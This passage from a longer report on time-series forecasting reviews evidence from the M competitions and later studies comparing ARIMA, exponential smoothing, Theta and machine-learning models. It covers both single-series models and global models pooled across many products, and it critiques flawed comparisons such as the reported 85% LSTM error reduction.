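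Five years later, Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, tested a larger set of methods on 111 series to try to explain why three earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. One of their benchmarks, Naive 2, forecasts by removing the average seasonal pattern from the data, repeating the latest adjusted value and restoring the pattern. Even this method was slightly more accurate than Box-Jenkins. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, report that Naive 2 beat Box-Jenkins by 1.4% and that single exponential smoothing, the version without a trend, beat it by 2.61%. These figures are apparently percentage points of MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, which measures each error relative to the actual value.

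The published discussion was heated. Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. Chris Chatfield doubted that Box-Jenkins could do so badly if properly applied, and suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". They replied that the evidence contradicted Priestley's theory, and recommended that Chatfield read some psychology on biases.

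Chatfield had a point, since one person had run every method in the study, and a specialist might have chosen better ARIMA models. But if Box-Jenkins needs a specialist to match an automatic method, a firm has to count the specialist's time as part of the cost of using Box-Jenkins.

### The M competition

Makridakis and Hibon answered the criticism with a larger test. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) regard it as the first true forecasting competition for time series, because the researchers had supplied all the methods themselves in the 1974 and 1979 studies. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results, comparing 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, 617 of them monthly. This time, an expert in each method made the forecasts. The organisers also added accuracy measures and extended the horizon to 18 months for monthly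 data.

The Box-Jenkins experts chose and checked each model by hand. This took more than an hour per series on average, so the organisers let them forecast a subsample of 111, taking every ninth series. All 1,001 would have taken about 25 forty-hour weeks. One of the automatic methods processed the full set in about three hours of computer time.

The extra work produced no detectable gain in accuracy. On the 111 series, the average rank of Box-Jenkins among the 24 methods was 0.09 places worse than that of single exponential smoothing with seasonal adjustment. A difference had to exceed 0.36 places to be significant at the 1% level. On the monthly series alone, Box-Jenkins was 0.06 places worse, and the threshold was 0.40. These results make an hour's work per series hard to justify, though a sample of 111 could have been too small to detect a small advantage for either method.

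Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods do no better than simple ones when the data are very noisy. Monthly and company-level series, such as a company's monthly sales, tend to be this noisy. Makridakis and colleagues also found that a simple average of six methods was more accurate overall than the individual methods it combined.

In their 1997 paper, Makridakis and Hibon compared an automatic Box-Jenkins program with the experts' forecasts for the same 111 series and found about the same accuracy. Earlier studies of automatic programs had found similar or better results. If software could match the experts, a lack of expertise could hardly explain the method's results. Automation also removed most of the labour, which had been the strongest practical objection to using ARIMA on many series.

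Outside specialists disagreed about how much the contest had settled. Newbold opposed using a single competition to resolve such a complex issue, according to *M1 competition*, a page from the organisers' research centre, MOFC. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) contains responses from seven outside experts. One of them, Everette Gardner, saw "no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere" in the results.

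On the 111 series, Gardner judged a complex system by Rudolf Lewandowski to be the best at long horizons on every measure. Its forecasts usually let the trend weaken over time, while many other methods extended a straight line too far. He was unconvinced by the six-method average because it did well on mean percentage error but not on median or squared error, and a firm would have to maintain six methods to use it.

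### M2 and M3

The M2 competition, published in 1993, tried to reproduce the conditions in which companies forecast. Participants worked in real time on 29 series, 23 of them from four companies, and could ask the companies for more information. Single smoothing again beat Box-Jenkins overall and at most horizons, and Naive 2 did too, by a smaller margin. These results support the earlier finding only modestly because there were just 29 series.

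M3 followed in 2000 with 3,003 series from business, economics, finance and demography, containing between 14 and 126 observations each. The table shows the sMAPE of several methods, in percent, as reported in the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues:

| Method | 1 period ahead | 12 periods ahead | 18 periods ahead | Average, 1 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
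| Damped smoothing | 8.8 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Box-Jenkins | 9.2 | 14.1 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Neural network | 9.0 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| Single smoothing | 9.5 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Naive 2 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 15.5 |

Box-Jenkins had an average error about 10% lower than Naive 2, so it captured patterns that the benchmark missed. It also beat single smoothing this time. But damped smoothing, which lets the trend fade as the horizon lengthens, was easier to use and more accurate at all three horizons in the table. Theta did better still, with an average error about 7% lower than Box-Jenkins.

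Hyndman calls the original description of Theta highly complicated and confusing. In 2003, he and Baki Billah showed that the method amounted to simple exponential smoothing with a steady drift, which made it easy to reproduce. The other outstanding entry came from ForecastPro, a commercial program that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. ARIMA contributed to one of the two best entries, even though using it for every series gave worse accuracy on average.

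### What a one-point gap means to one shop

Suppose a shop sells about 100 units of a product each month. With the average errors from M3, its forecasts would miss by about 14 units using Box-Jenkins, 13 using Theta and 15.5 using Naive 2. Changing from Box-Jenkins to Theta would reduce the error by about one unit a month.

The shop would have trouble seeing this one-unit gap in its own records. If the monthly differences between the two methods' misses are independent and have a standard deviation of 8 units, the average difference over twelve months has a standard error of 8/√12, or 2.3 units, more than twice the gap. The shop would need 256 months of records, or over 21 years, for the gap to equal two standard errors.

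Such a small gap was detectable in M3 because the contest covered thousands of series. For one month from each of 3,003 independent series with the same variation, the standard error is only 0.15 units. The contest's ranking is therefore useful to a firm choosing one default method for thousands of products, but the method that ranked third could easily do best for a single product.

### Why a better fit can give a worse forecast

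The early results understandably puzzled statisticians, because simple exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA. A procedure that can choose any ARIMA model can therefore fit past data at least as well as smoothing does. It can still forecast worse, because the software has to choose and estimate the model from a short, noisy record.

Makridakis reports that, across series, the correlation between a model's fit and its later forecast accuracy was only about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead, about 0.1 by the fifth, and zero by the twelfth. For a firm making a one-year forecast from monthly data, a close fit to past sales was therefore no guide to accuracy in the final month.

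Errors in the estimated weights are one cause. Even if a model has the right form, its weights partly reflect the accidents of the years used to estimate them. For a model with *k* weights estimated from *n* observations, a standard approximation for one period ahead is

$$\text{expected squared error} \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable shocks. Differencing leaves 35 values from a 48-month record. Estimating two weights from them adds about 6% to the expected squared error, and estimating seven adds 20%. The five extra weights have to lower the shock variance by about 12% just to break even. A penalty such as AICc exists to prevent this kind of loss, but Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure, which uses it, appeared only in 2008, after all three of these contests.

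The analyst or software may also choose the wrong orders. Makridakis and Hibon (1997) argue that there are practically never enough data to identify the seasonal part of an ARIMA model with confidence. They tested this by applying an automatic Box-Jenkins program to all 1,001 series from the M competition and changing one step at a time. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting the model made the forecasts slightly but consistently more accurate, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

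They then skipped identification and used the same small model for every seasonally adjusted series. Models with one or two past values, or with one past value and one past error, forecast at least as accurately as the individually chosen models. Models with only past errors did worse at short horizons. Studying autocorrelation charts took much of the analyst's time but apparently did not improve average accuracy on these data.

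The largest improvement came from changing how the models handled trend. Differencing lets a model carry recent growth forward indefinitely, as the airline model does. Makridakis and Hibon tried four ways of weakening the trend as the horizon lengthened, and all four consistently beat differencing. When ARMA models (ARIMA without the differencing) handled trend the same way as the best smoothing methods, they were slightly more accurate than those methods. So the weighted sums of past values and errors were sound, and the poor results came mostly from how the models handled trend.

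Suppose, for example, that sales have been growing by 2 units a month. A straight-line forecast adds 24 units over the next year. A damped forecast that multiplies the monthly growth by 0.9 each month, starting with the first, adds about 13. If growth stops at once, the damped forecast ends the year about 13 units too high and the straight-line forecast 24 too high. If growth continues unchanged, the straight-line forecast is right and the damped forecast is about 11 units too low. Damping helps on average when growth often slows, which was evidently common in the contest data.

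Patterns can also change after the analyst fits the model, and then even correct orders and well-estimated weights can mislead. Makridakis gives the example of inflation-adjusted copper prices, which appear to fall over about two years of monthly data, stay level over 14 years, rise over several decades and fall over the whole period since 1800. A model fitted to any one of these periods could describe it well and still forecast the wrong direction. He also cites a study in which 17% of actual values fell outside the 95% prediction interval one period ahead and 26% fell outside it six periods ahead. The share would have been about 5% if the models had been right and the patterns constant.

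### Counting the evidence for simplicity

By 2015, researchers had compared simple and complex methods in many other settings. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons. In 81 of these (84%), the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. Across the 25 papers that gave usable figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

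Of the 97 comparisons, 62 involved methods that extrapolate a series from its past, as ARIMA and smoothing do. The simple method did at least as well as the complex one in 51 of those 62. In the 12 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27.5% larger on average. The other comparisons covered human judgement, models with causal variables, and ways of combining forecasts.

These counts depend on an unusual definition of simplicity. Green and Armstrong call a forecasting process simple if its users can understand the method, how the model represents earlier knowledge, how its parts fit together, and how the forecasts bear on decisions. They explicitly exclude the number of variables and the effort needed to build the model. Managers have good reasons to want a method that people can explain, since its mistakes are easier to find. But because the definition ignores effort,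 the counts don't measure whether an analyst's time was worth its cost.

Others disagreed with Green and Armstrong about what counts as complex. Many people who answered their request for evidence equated complexity with the number of variables, so Green and Armstrong set aside most of the studies these respondents proposed. Henry Brighton and Gerd Gigerenzer, writing in the same special issue, regarded combining forecasts as a step away from simplicity, whereas Green and Armstrong counted it as simple. The researchers behind one neural-network study rejected the review's analysis of their findings.

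The definition is hard to apply to ARIMA. Single smoothing counts as simple and Box-Jenkins as complex, yet an ARIMA(0,1,1) model and single smoothing can produce identical forecasts. For M3, Green and Armstrong also put rule-based forecasting, which Armstrong had helped to develop, in the simple group. That group's errors were less than 1% lower than those of 17 more complex methods.

The corresponding figure for the first M competition was 34%, but it can't be used to judge ARIMA because it comes from the results for the full set of series, and the Box-Jenkins experts forecast only 111 of them. Averaging over many methods can also make simple methods look better than they would against the best complex method, which is the one a firm would consider buying.

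Green and Armstrong call their assessment crude and don't claim that it is comprehensive or definitive. They spent more than two years asking for evidence that complexity improves accuracy under some conditions, and reported finding no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. The M4 competition produced such evidence a few years later. Makridakis and Petropoulos report that a complex hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods won with an error 9.4% below that of a simple combination.

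## Do machine-learning models beat seasonal ARIMA when each is fitted to one series?

By the time of M4, seasonal ARIMA had become a simple method, with software choosing the model automatically. Neural networks were the complex alternative, needing more computing and more decisions. The M4 winner learned partly from many series at once, but a firm forecasting its total revenue may have only that one series. Such a firm needs to know whether a machine-learning model can beat ARIMA as a local model, fitted to the same few years of data.

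### Turning a forecast into a regression

Most machine-learning models predict one column of a table from the other columns. To forecast with them, an analyst slides a window along the series and records, for each month, the sales of the months just before it. With a three-month window, sales of 100, 104, 103, 108 and 110 give this table:

| Three months earlier | Two months earlier | Last month | This month |
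|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 103 | 108 |
| 104 | 103 | 108 | 110 |
| 103 | 108 | 110 | ? |

The model learns from the complete rows and then predicts the missing value. A five-month window turns 48 months of sales into 43 complete rows, and a twelve-month window gives 36. A window shorter than twelve months leaves out the same month of the previous year, so the analyst has to add the calendar month as a column or remove the seasonal pattern first and restore it afterwards.

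An ordinary linear regression on this table is an autoregressive model, the "AR" in ARIMA. A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron, uses several weighted sums instead of one and bends each of them:

$$\hat{y} = v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, g\left(w_{j0} + w_{j1}x_1 + \dots + w_{jN}x_N\right), \qquad g(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The *x* values are the *N* past months in the window. Each of the *H* hidden nodes computes its own weighted sum of them, and *g* converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A node can therefore stay near 0 until sales pass some level and then rise toward 1, which lets the network respond differently to large and small changes. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the complete rows. Different starting weights can lead to different forecasts, so researchers usually train a network several times and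 average the forecasts.

The largest such network in the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues had 78 weights, 66 of them in its eleven hidden nodes and 12 in its output. The airline model has two coefficients and an error variance. The shortest training record in that study had 63 months, which give only 58 complete rows, so the largest network had more weights than examples to learn from. (The count somewhat overstates its flexibility, since stopping the training early or penalising large weights restrains a network.)

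An LSTM, short for long short-term memory network, reads the months in order and carries a memory, *c*, from one to the next:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate, *f*, and the input gate, *i*, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes each month. If the memory is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new candidate value 0.4, the memory becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. An output gate then controls how much of the memory affects the forecast. This design can retain information over long periods, but it needs many weights. The LSTM in the 2018 study had only six memory units but needed 199 or 247 weights, depending on how the software arranged its inputs.

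### Why trees can't follow a trend

A regression tree sorts the rows of the table with yes-or-no questions, such as whether last month's sales were above 150. At each step the software picks the question that most reduces the squared error. The forecast for a new month is the average outcome of the training rows in the same final group. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, each grown from a random sample of the rows.

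A tree forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so its forecast can't be higher than the largest of them. Suppose sales rise by exactly 2 units a month, from 100 to 194 over four years, and the tree's top group contains the five rows in which last month's sales were above 183. The outcomes in those rows run from 186 to 194, so the tree forecasts 190 for next month, when sales will be 196, and 190 for every month after that. A year ahead, sales reach 218 and the tree is 28 units too low, whereas the airline model forecasts this series perfectly. Boosted trees add up constants instead of averaging outcomes, but their total also stops changing once the inputs pass the last threshold.

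The usual remedy is differencing, which here means fitting the trees to monthly changes. In the example every change is 2, which a tree can easily forecast. *Comparing statistical and machine learning methods for time series forecasting* (Schmid, Roidl and Pauly, 2023) simulated waiting lines and found that differencing cut a random forest's mean squared error by about a fifth.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues (2010) found the opposite on 1,045 real monthly business series from the M3 data. Differencing raised the sMAPE of one-month-ahead forecasts from 12.1% to 15.3% for a single tree and from 8.6% to 17.9% for a neural network. The researchers suggest that the level of sales is itself useful information, for example when unusually high sales tend to fall back. Differencing probably harms ARIMA's forecasts less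 because, unlike a regression on a few past changes, ARIMA has error terms that can cancel much of the noise differencing adds.

### Early tests of neural networks

The automated neural network in M3 was about as accurate as Box-Jenkins. The organisers of the NN3 competition tested whether networks had improved since by asking for forecasts 18 months ahead on 111 of the M3 monthly series. Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011) report in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* that the contest drew 59 submissions and that only one neural network had a lower sMAPE than damped exponential smoothing, although several beat the M3 network. A new and complex statistical method came first overall.

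The successful network was an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections stay at random values while training adjusts only the output weights. Its sMAPE was 15.2%, against 16.0% for Autobox, a commercial program that automates Box-Jenkins modelling. Autobox did better on MASE, with 1.18 against the network's 1.25. The network was also the best of 22 neural and related entries, and a firm would not have known in advance which one to pick.

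Two NN3 results were more encouraging for machine learning. Echo state networks beat every other method on the short, seasonal series, which resemble many business records and which Crone and colleagues considered the hardest. Averages of several machine-learning models also beat averages of statistical ones. *MLP ensembles improve long term prediction accuracy over single networks* (2011) describes a prize-winning entry that trained 15 small networks on each series and used the median of their forecasts.

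Ahmed and colleagues compared eight machine-learning models, but did not include ARIMA or smoothing. The multilayer perceptron ranked first, followed by Gaussian processes, which forecast from past windows similar to the current one. Part of the perceptron's advantage came from an option to use no hidden nodes, which makes it a linear model. It still ranked first on the series where the software selected hidden nodes, though by a smaller margin. Training took 1.6 minutes per series on a computer of the time, or about 27 hours for a thousand products.

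### The 2018 study

Makridakis and colleagues made the missing comparison by testing ten machine-learning models against eight statistical ones on the last 18 months of the same 1,045 series. This table shows some of their results for forecasts one month ahead. Fit error is the mean squared error on the training months, as a percentage of the squared average level, and computing time is a multiple of the naive method's.

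| Method | sMAPE (%) | Fit error (%) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 7.12 | 2.30 | 36 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 7.19 | 2.59 | 47 |
| Theta | 7.23 | 2.36 | 6 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17 | 2.11 | 47 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.39 | 2.11 | 83 |
| Naive 2 | 8.58 | 3.66 | 1.3 |
| Support vector regression | 8.88 | 2.11 | 10 |
| Regression tree | 10.28 | 1.74 | 9 |
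| LSTM | 11.67 | 1.84 | 49 |

The perceptron's error was 17% higher than ARIMA's, and the LSTM's was 62% higher. Eight of the ten machine-learning models did worse on sMAPE than the Naive 2 benchmark.

All the machine-learning models in the table fitted the past more closely than ARIMA did, and all of them forecast worse. The regression tree and the LSTM had the closest fits and the largest forecast errors, a pattern typical of overfitting. Automatic ARIMA penalises each extra parameter, whereas the perceptron trained for up to 500 rounds with no rule for stopping when it began to fit noise. The Bayesian neural network has the same layout as the perceptron but favours small weights, which produce smoother forecasts, and it was slightly more accurate.

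For longer horizons, the researchers kept only the two best machine-learning models and tried three ways of using them. An iterated forecast feeds each month's forecast back in as an input for the next, as ARIMA does. A direct network has 18 outputs, one for each future month. The most laborious option trains 18 separate networks. These are the averages over all 18 months:

| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Computing time |
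|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 | 74 |
| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 11.26 | 0.92 | 57 |
| Bayesian network, iterated | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Perceptron, iterated | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Single smoothing | 11.26 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Perceptron, 18 networks | 12.77 | 1.01 | 4,007 |
| Naive 2 | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Perceptron, 18 outputs | 13.49 | 1.08 | 439 |

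ARIMA had the lowest MASE, and Theta the lowest sMAPE. But on MASE, both iterated networks slightly beat single smoothing, and the Bayesian network came within 0.01 of ETS. The paper's summary is therefore too strong when it says that statistical methods dominated on both measures and at every horizon.

The iterated perceptron took more than three times as long as ARIMA and had an 8% higher MASE. Training 18 networks took over 50 times as long as ARIMA and gave worse forecasts than iterating a single network. But ARIMA itself took about 43 times as long as Theta, a simple method, for almost the same accuracy.

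### Was the test fair to the networks?

The perceptron's inputs covered at most the five previous months and the LSTM's only three, so neither included sales from the same month a year earlier. This explains much of why removing the seasonal pattern before training cut the perceptron's one-month error from 9.15% to 8.16%. A network can hardly learn a yearly pattern from raw data with a five-month window, so the improvement doesn't show that networks in general can't learn seasonality.

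In the main comparison, the researchers removed the seasonal pattern from the networks' data, which reduces the handicap of the short window. Single smoothing also had no separate access to last year's value. It used similarly adjusted data and one smoothing weight, and its error one month ahead was 7.25%, lower than that of any machine-learning model in the study. The short window therefore can't fully explain why the networks were less accurate.

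The LSTM's poor result is easier to explain by the study's design. The researchers judged it too slow to tune for each series, so they chose one design on a sample of series and used it throughout. The three-month window also gave the LSTM little history to use, although it is designed to learn from long sequences. They tested it only one month ahead. Its 11.67% is good evidence against a small, untuned LSTM, but we can infer little from it about how well a carefully designed one could do.

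The researchers chose how to prepare the data in a way that favoured the perceptron. They compared ten preparations on the held-out months, which a firm forecasting the future can't do, and used the one that gave the perceptron the best MASE. The one with the best sMAPE would have lowered the perceptron's error to 7.96%, still above ARIMA's 7.19%. The other machine-learning models had to use the same preparation as the perceptron, which may have hurt some of them.

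Combining networks had helped in NN3, but when the researchers trained 100 perceptrons per series here, they found that combining them brought a negligible gain in accuracy. They acknowledged that longer series might have suited the networks better. In later work on the M3 data, combinations of deep-learning models beat most standard methods but required much more computation.

### The claim that LSTM cuts errors by 85%

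Makridakis and colleagues began their study after reading a 2017 paper whose share-price forecasts looked too accurate for a series close to a random walk. They asked its authors for the details needed to replicate it, then asked the journal's editor for help, but never received the details.

Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018) made a better-known claim of this kind in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*. They compared an LSTM with ARIMA on six share-index series and six economic series, and reported that the LSTM reduced errors by 84% to 87% on average. Schmid and colleagues cite work by this group as evidence that machine learning can beat traditional models.

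The 84% average error reduction for the economic series is misleading because the paper averages the root mean squared error (RMSE) across series before calculating the reduction. RMSE is in each series' own units, and the US money supply, measured in billions of dollars, accounts for 84% of ARIMA's total error on the six economic series. The LSTM reduced the error by only 1% for medical prices, 17% for food prices and 18% for housing prices. Averaging the six percentage reductions instead gives 47%.

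The reductions are large for every share index, which is harder to believe. For the S&P 500, the RMSE fell from 55.3 points with ARIMA to 7.8 with the LSTM. Squared error therefore fell by 98%, so the LSTM would have had to predict nearly all of the monthly movement that ARIMA missed. Nobody is known to forecast share prices anywhere near this well. The paper doesn't include a naive forecast, and comparing against one would have made the problem more obvious.

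A data leak may explain these results. The printed code gives the LSTM the actual value for a test month as input, then scores the forecast against that same value. The listing leaves out some steps, including the data transformation, so the program that produced the results may have worked differently. But such a leak would account for the numbers and fit the paper's odd finding that the LSTM did as well after one pass through the data as after many.

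The ARIMA model was a weak baseline too. Siami Namin and Siami Namin used a non-seasonal ARIMA(5,1,0) for every series, which predicts each change from the previous five and uses no past forecast errors. They acknowledged that it might not be the best choice. They refit ARIMA each month as new data arrived, while the printed code trains the LSTM only once. This should have helped ARIMA, so it can't explain the LSTM's lead.

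Siami-Namini, Tavakoli and Siami Namin (2019) later reported in *A Comparative Analysis of Forecasting Financial Time Series* that an LSTM processing the data both forwards and backwards reduced errors by a further 38%. They tested it only on share data, so the follow-up provides no evidence about sales or revenue.

### One company at a time

Results from studies of individual businesses are mixed. Schmid and colleagues cite one study in which an LSTM forecast a furniture retailer's sales better than ARIMA, and another in which seasonal ARIMA with outside variables beat neural networks on daily hotel demand. In a master's thesis, *Forecasting of Corporate Revenues with Machine Learning Models versus Traditional Methods*, Pattenden (2023) forecast the quarterly revenues of Amazon, Microsoft and Netflix. A very small seasonal ARIMA model, which used a single past value of the logged and seasonally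 differenced data, had errors 12% to 72% lower than the best machine-learning model for each company. This supports the argument for simplicity, but the three firms were unusually successful and had only 32 to 52 quarters of data each.

A paper that tries many machine-learning models on one series and reports the winner will usually find one that beats ARIMA by chance, even if none is more accurate in the long run. If ARIMA and eight such models were equally accurate in the long run, ARIMA would come first on only about one series in nine.

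*LLMs on Tabular Data with Limited Semantics* (2026) compared eight such models with ARIMA on 76 months of data about how long an industrial firm took to retrofit cars. The best of them, a boosted-tree model called LightGBM, had a mean absolute error of 3.16, against 4.19 for ARIMA. The paper also gives R², which is zero for a model no better than always forecasting the test data's average and negative for a worse one. LightGBM's was −1.90 and ARIMA's was −0.01. The spread of the actual values follows from the RMSE and R²:

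$$s = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

This gives 2.2 for LightGBM and 4.9 for ARIMA. If both had forecast the same months, the two numbers would match. LightGBM was apparently scored on easier data, so its 25% lead is weak evidence that it forecasts better. The comparison also lacked a seasonal ARIMA model.

Leaving out the seasonal terms is a common flaw. *Leveraging Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Store Sales Forecasting* (2025) used a fixed ARIMA(1,0,1) for every store's weekly sales. ARIMA received the same prepared inputs as the other models, which may have made up for some of the missing seasonal structure. But the researchers took logarithms of sales for the LSTM but not for ARIMA, so the two models differed in more than their design.

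A comparison can also be unfair to the networks. *Quantum Recurrent Architectures for Financial Time Series Prediction* (2026) tests several networks on one monthly revenue series and gives them only the four preceding months, while the seasonal ARIMA model they are compared with can use the value from a year earlier. The paper trains each network from ten sets of random starting weights and applies a significance test to the ten results. This test can show that a network's lead or deficit doesn't depend on its starting weights, but even a very small p-value wouldn't show that the same would happen with another company's revenue.

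The choice of test period can matter as much as the choice of model. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, found that seasonal ARIMA and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, switched places in the ranking when they were tested on forecasts from a series of successive dates. The scaling that networks need before training is also a source of error, because Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it can leak information. If the software scales sales by the highest value in the whole record, including the test months, the network's inputs reveal how high sales will go.

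Locally fitted trees may suit some business data better than they suit ordinary monthly totals. *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting* found that XGBoost, fitted locally, was more accurate than statistical baselines and deep networks on shop data with intermittent demand, many missing values and frequent product changes. The researchers tested each type of model the way firms typically use it, so the result reflects differences in working practices as well as in models. Retailers with such data still have a reason to try boosted trees.

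Results from a recent test on 59 ordinary monthly series agree with the 2018 study. *4Cast Lab* (2026) introduces a free machine-learning application and compares it with established forecasting software on series from M4. At its default settings, the application was less accurate than the statistical models. Its developers conclude that, at those settings, it "cannot replace a specialized forecasting library" for trending series with no outside variables.

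## What changes when one model learns from thousands of series?

A single product with 48 months of sales gives a neural network very little to learn from. A firm with a thousand such products has 48,000 monthly figures, and a global model can learn from all of them. Machine-learning methods had mostly been less accurate than ARIMA on single series. They did much better once they could pool data, first as part of a hybrid in the M4 forecasting competition in 2018 and then on their own in M5 in 2020.

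### Pooling the data

Global training starts with the same sliding-window table as a local model. The analyst builds one for each product, stacks them into a single table and fits one model to it. Products that sell in the thousands would dominate the fit, so the analyst usually divides each series by its own average or by another measure of its size. These are three months of sales for two invented products:

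| Product | Average monthly sales | Last three months | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 200 | 180, 200, 220 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 |
| Teapots | 10 | 9, 12, 11 | 0.90, 1.20, 1.10 |

Suppose the window is two months long, and the fit to all the rows gives a constant of 0.1, a weight of 0.6 on the latest month and a weight of 0.3 on the month before. The next coffee forecast is 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 1.06, or 212 units after multiplying by 200. The same constant and weights give 1.12 for teapots, or 11.2 units, and could be used to forecast a thousand other products.

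Scaling also removes information. A road sensor's reading of the share of time a lane is occupied can't exceed 1, but the scaled values don't show how close a series is to that limit. Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman tested the effect of scaling in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* with one neural network on many datasets. Scaling lowered the network's MASE by 5% on average but raised its error in the original units by 2%. Adding the scale of each series as an input preserved the improvement in MASE without increasing the error in the original units.

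A global model learns its weights from all the products, but it still forecasts each product from only that product's own past. It doesn't use this month's coffee sales to forecast next month's teapot sales, as a multivariate model would.

### Why the series need not be alike

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that one function can reproduce the forecasts of any set of local models, each fitted to a single series, however different the series are. Forecasters had long assumed that pooling works only for similar series, such as different flavours of one drink.

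A local method such as automatic ARIMA takes a sales history and returns a forecast, and it would return the same forecast for two products with identical histories. Someone could therefore list every history and its forecast in one lookup table. That table is a single function that gives exactly the same forecasts as the thousand local models.

A single forecasting model can fit different products because its input is each product's own past, which usually shows what kind of product it is. An ordinary regression that predicts ice-cream and umbrella sales from temperature alone lacks this information. No single function of temperature fits both, because at 30 degrees ice-cream sales are high and umbrella sales are low.

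Global models need longer windows than local ones because they have to tell different series apart. Two products can have the same sales for the last three months even though only one has a Christmas peak, and a model with a three-month window must give both the same forecast. The proof shows only that a suitable function exists. Software still has to find one that works on future data, which a lookup table would not.

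### A count for 1,000 products

Take 1,000 products with 48 months of sales each. A firm could fit the airline model to each one, or fit one linear model with a 24-month window to all of them:

| | Airline model for each product | One global linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in each model | 3 | 25 |
| Number of models | 1,000 | 1 |
| Parameters in total | 3,000 | 25 |
| Usable months or rows | 35 per product | 24,000 |
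| Months or rows per parameter | 12 | 960 |

A firm could not fit the 25-parameter model to one product, because 48 months of data leave only 24 complete rows. Pooling all the products gives the same model far more data per parameter than the airline model has.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman make this precise with a standard result from learning theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. It applies to *K* independent series with *N* independent observations each, and to errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

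$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{training}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

Here |*H*| is the number of solutions the fitting procedure could have chosen. The more there are, the more likely it is that one fits the past by luck. A computer stores each parameter as one of about 2<sup>64</sup> values, so fitting 3,000 parameters means choosing among 2<sup>64 × 3,000</sup> solutions, and fitting 25 means choosing among 2<sup>64 × 25</sup>.

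With 35 observations per product and δ at 5%, the square root is 1.38 for the local models and 0.13 for the global one. The local figure guarantees nothing, since no error can exceed 1. ARIMA does much better in practice than this worst case, so only the comparison between the two figures is informative. Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat this comparison as a rule of thumb, because a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

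Under this formula, a global model could have 3,000 parameters, enough for a modest neural network, before its bound became as loose as that of the 1,000 airline models. The limit falls to 30 parameters with ten products and to three with one product, where pooling has no benefit.

The argument assumes that the series are roughly independent, but a recession or a hard winter can affect all of a firm's products together. The bound also covers only the average error over all the products. For any single series, a local model of the same type has the better worst case, because its parameters have to suit only that series.

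### Pooled models on real data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted global models to the 617 monthly series from the first M competition, using ordinary least squares and no seasonal adjustment. A global model with 25 weights forecast more accurately than exponential smoothing, Theta and automatic ARIMA, which used about 1,600 parameters across the same series. The error fell by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13, the shortest length that includes all three sales figures in the airline equation. The model had apparently learned from the data a pattern that Box and Jenkins specified by hand.

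The local models fitted the training data more closely than the global ones but lost more of their accuracy on new data. Here the classical models were the ones that overfitted, a risk the bound describes. In another test, Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the M4 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each. Accuracy improved, although the series within a random group are no more alike than those in the whole set. A single linear model was evidently too simple for 48,000 series, and using ten models increased the total number of parameters.

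Other results favour ARIMA. On the M3 monthly data, the global linear model was much less accurate than the local methods, and a global neural network only came close to matching them. The window of past values could be no longer than the shortest series in the set. With the short series removed and longer windows, the linear model beat the local methods. A firm that launches many new products, and so has many short series, would face the same limit.

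Pooling very different series also reduced accuracy. When all of M4 was pooled, from hourly to yearly series, and only the last 12 values were used, the one-step-ahead MASE was 0.93 for the linear model and 0.81 for a neural network, against 0.76 for automatic ARIMA. The network matched ARIMA only when it was also given the frequency and other features of each series.

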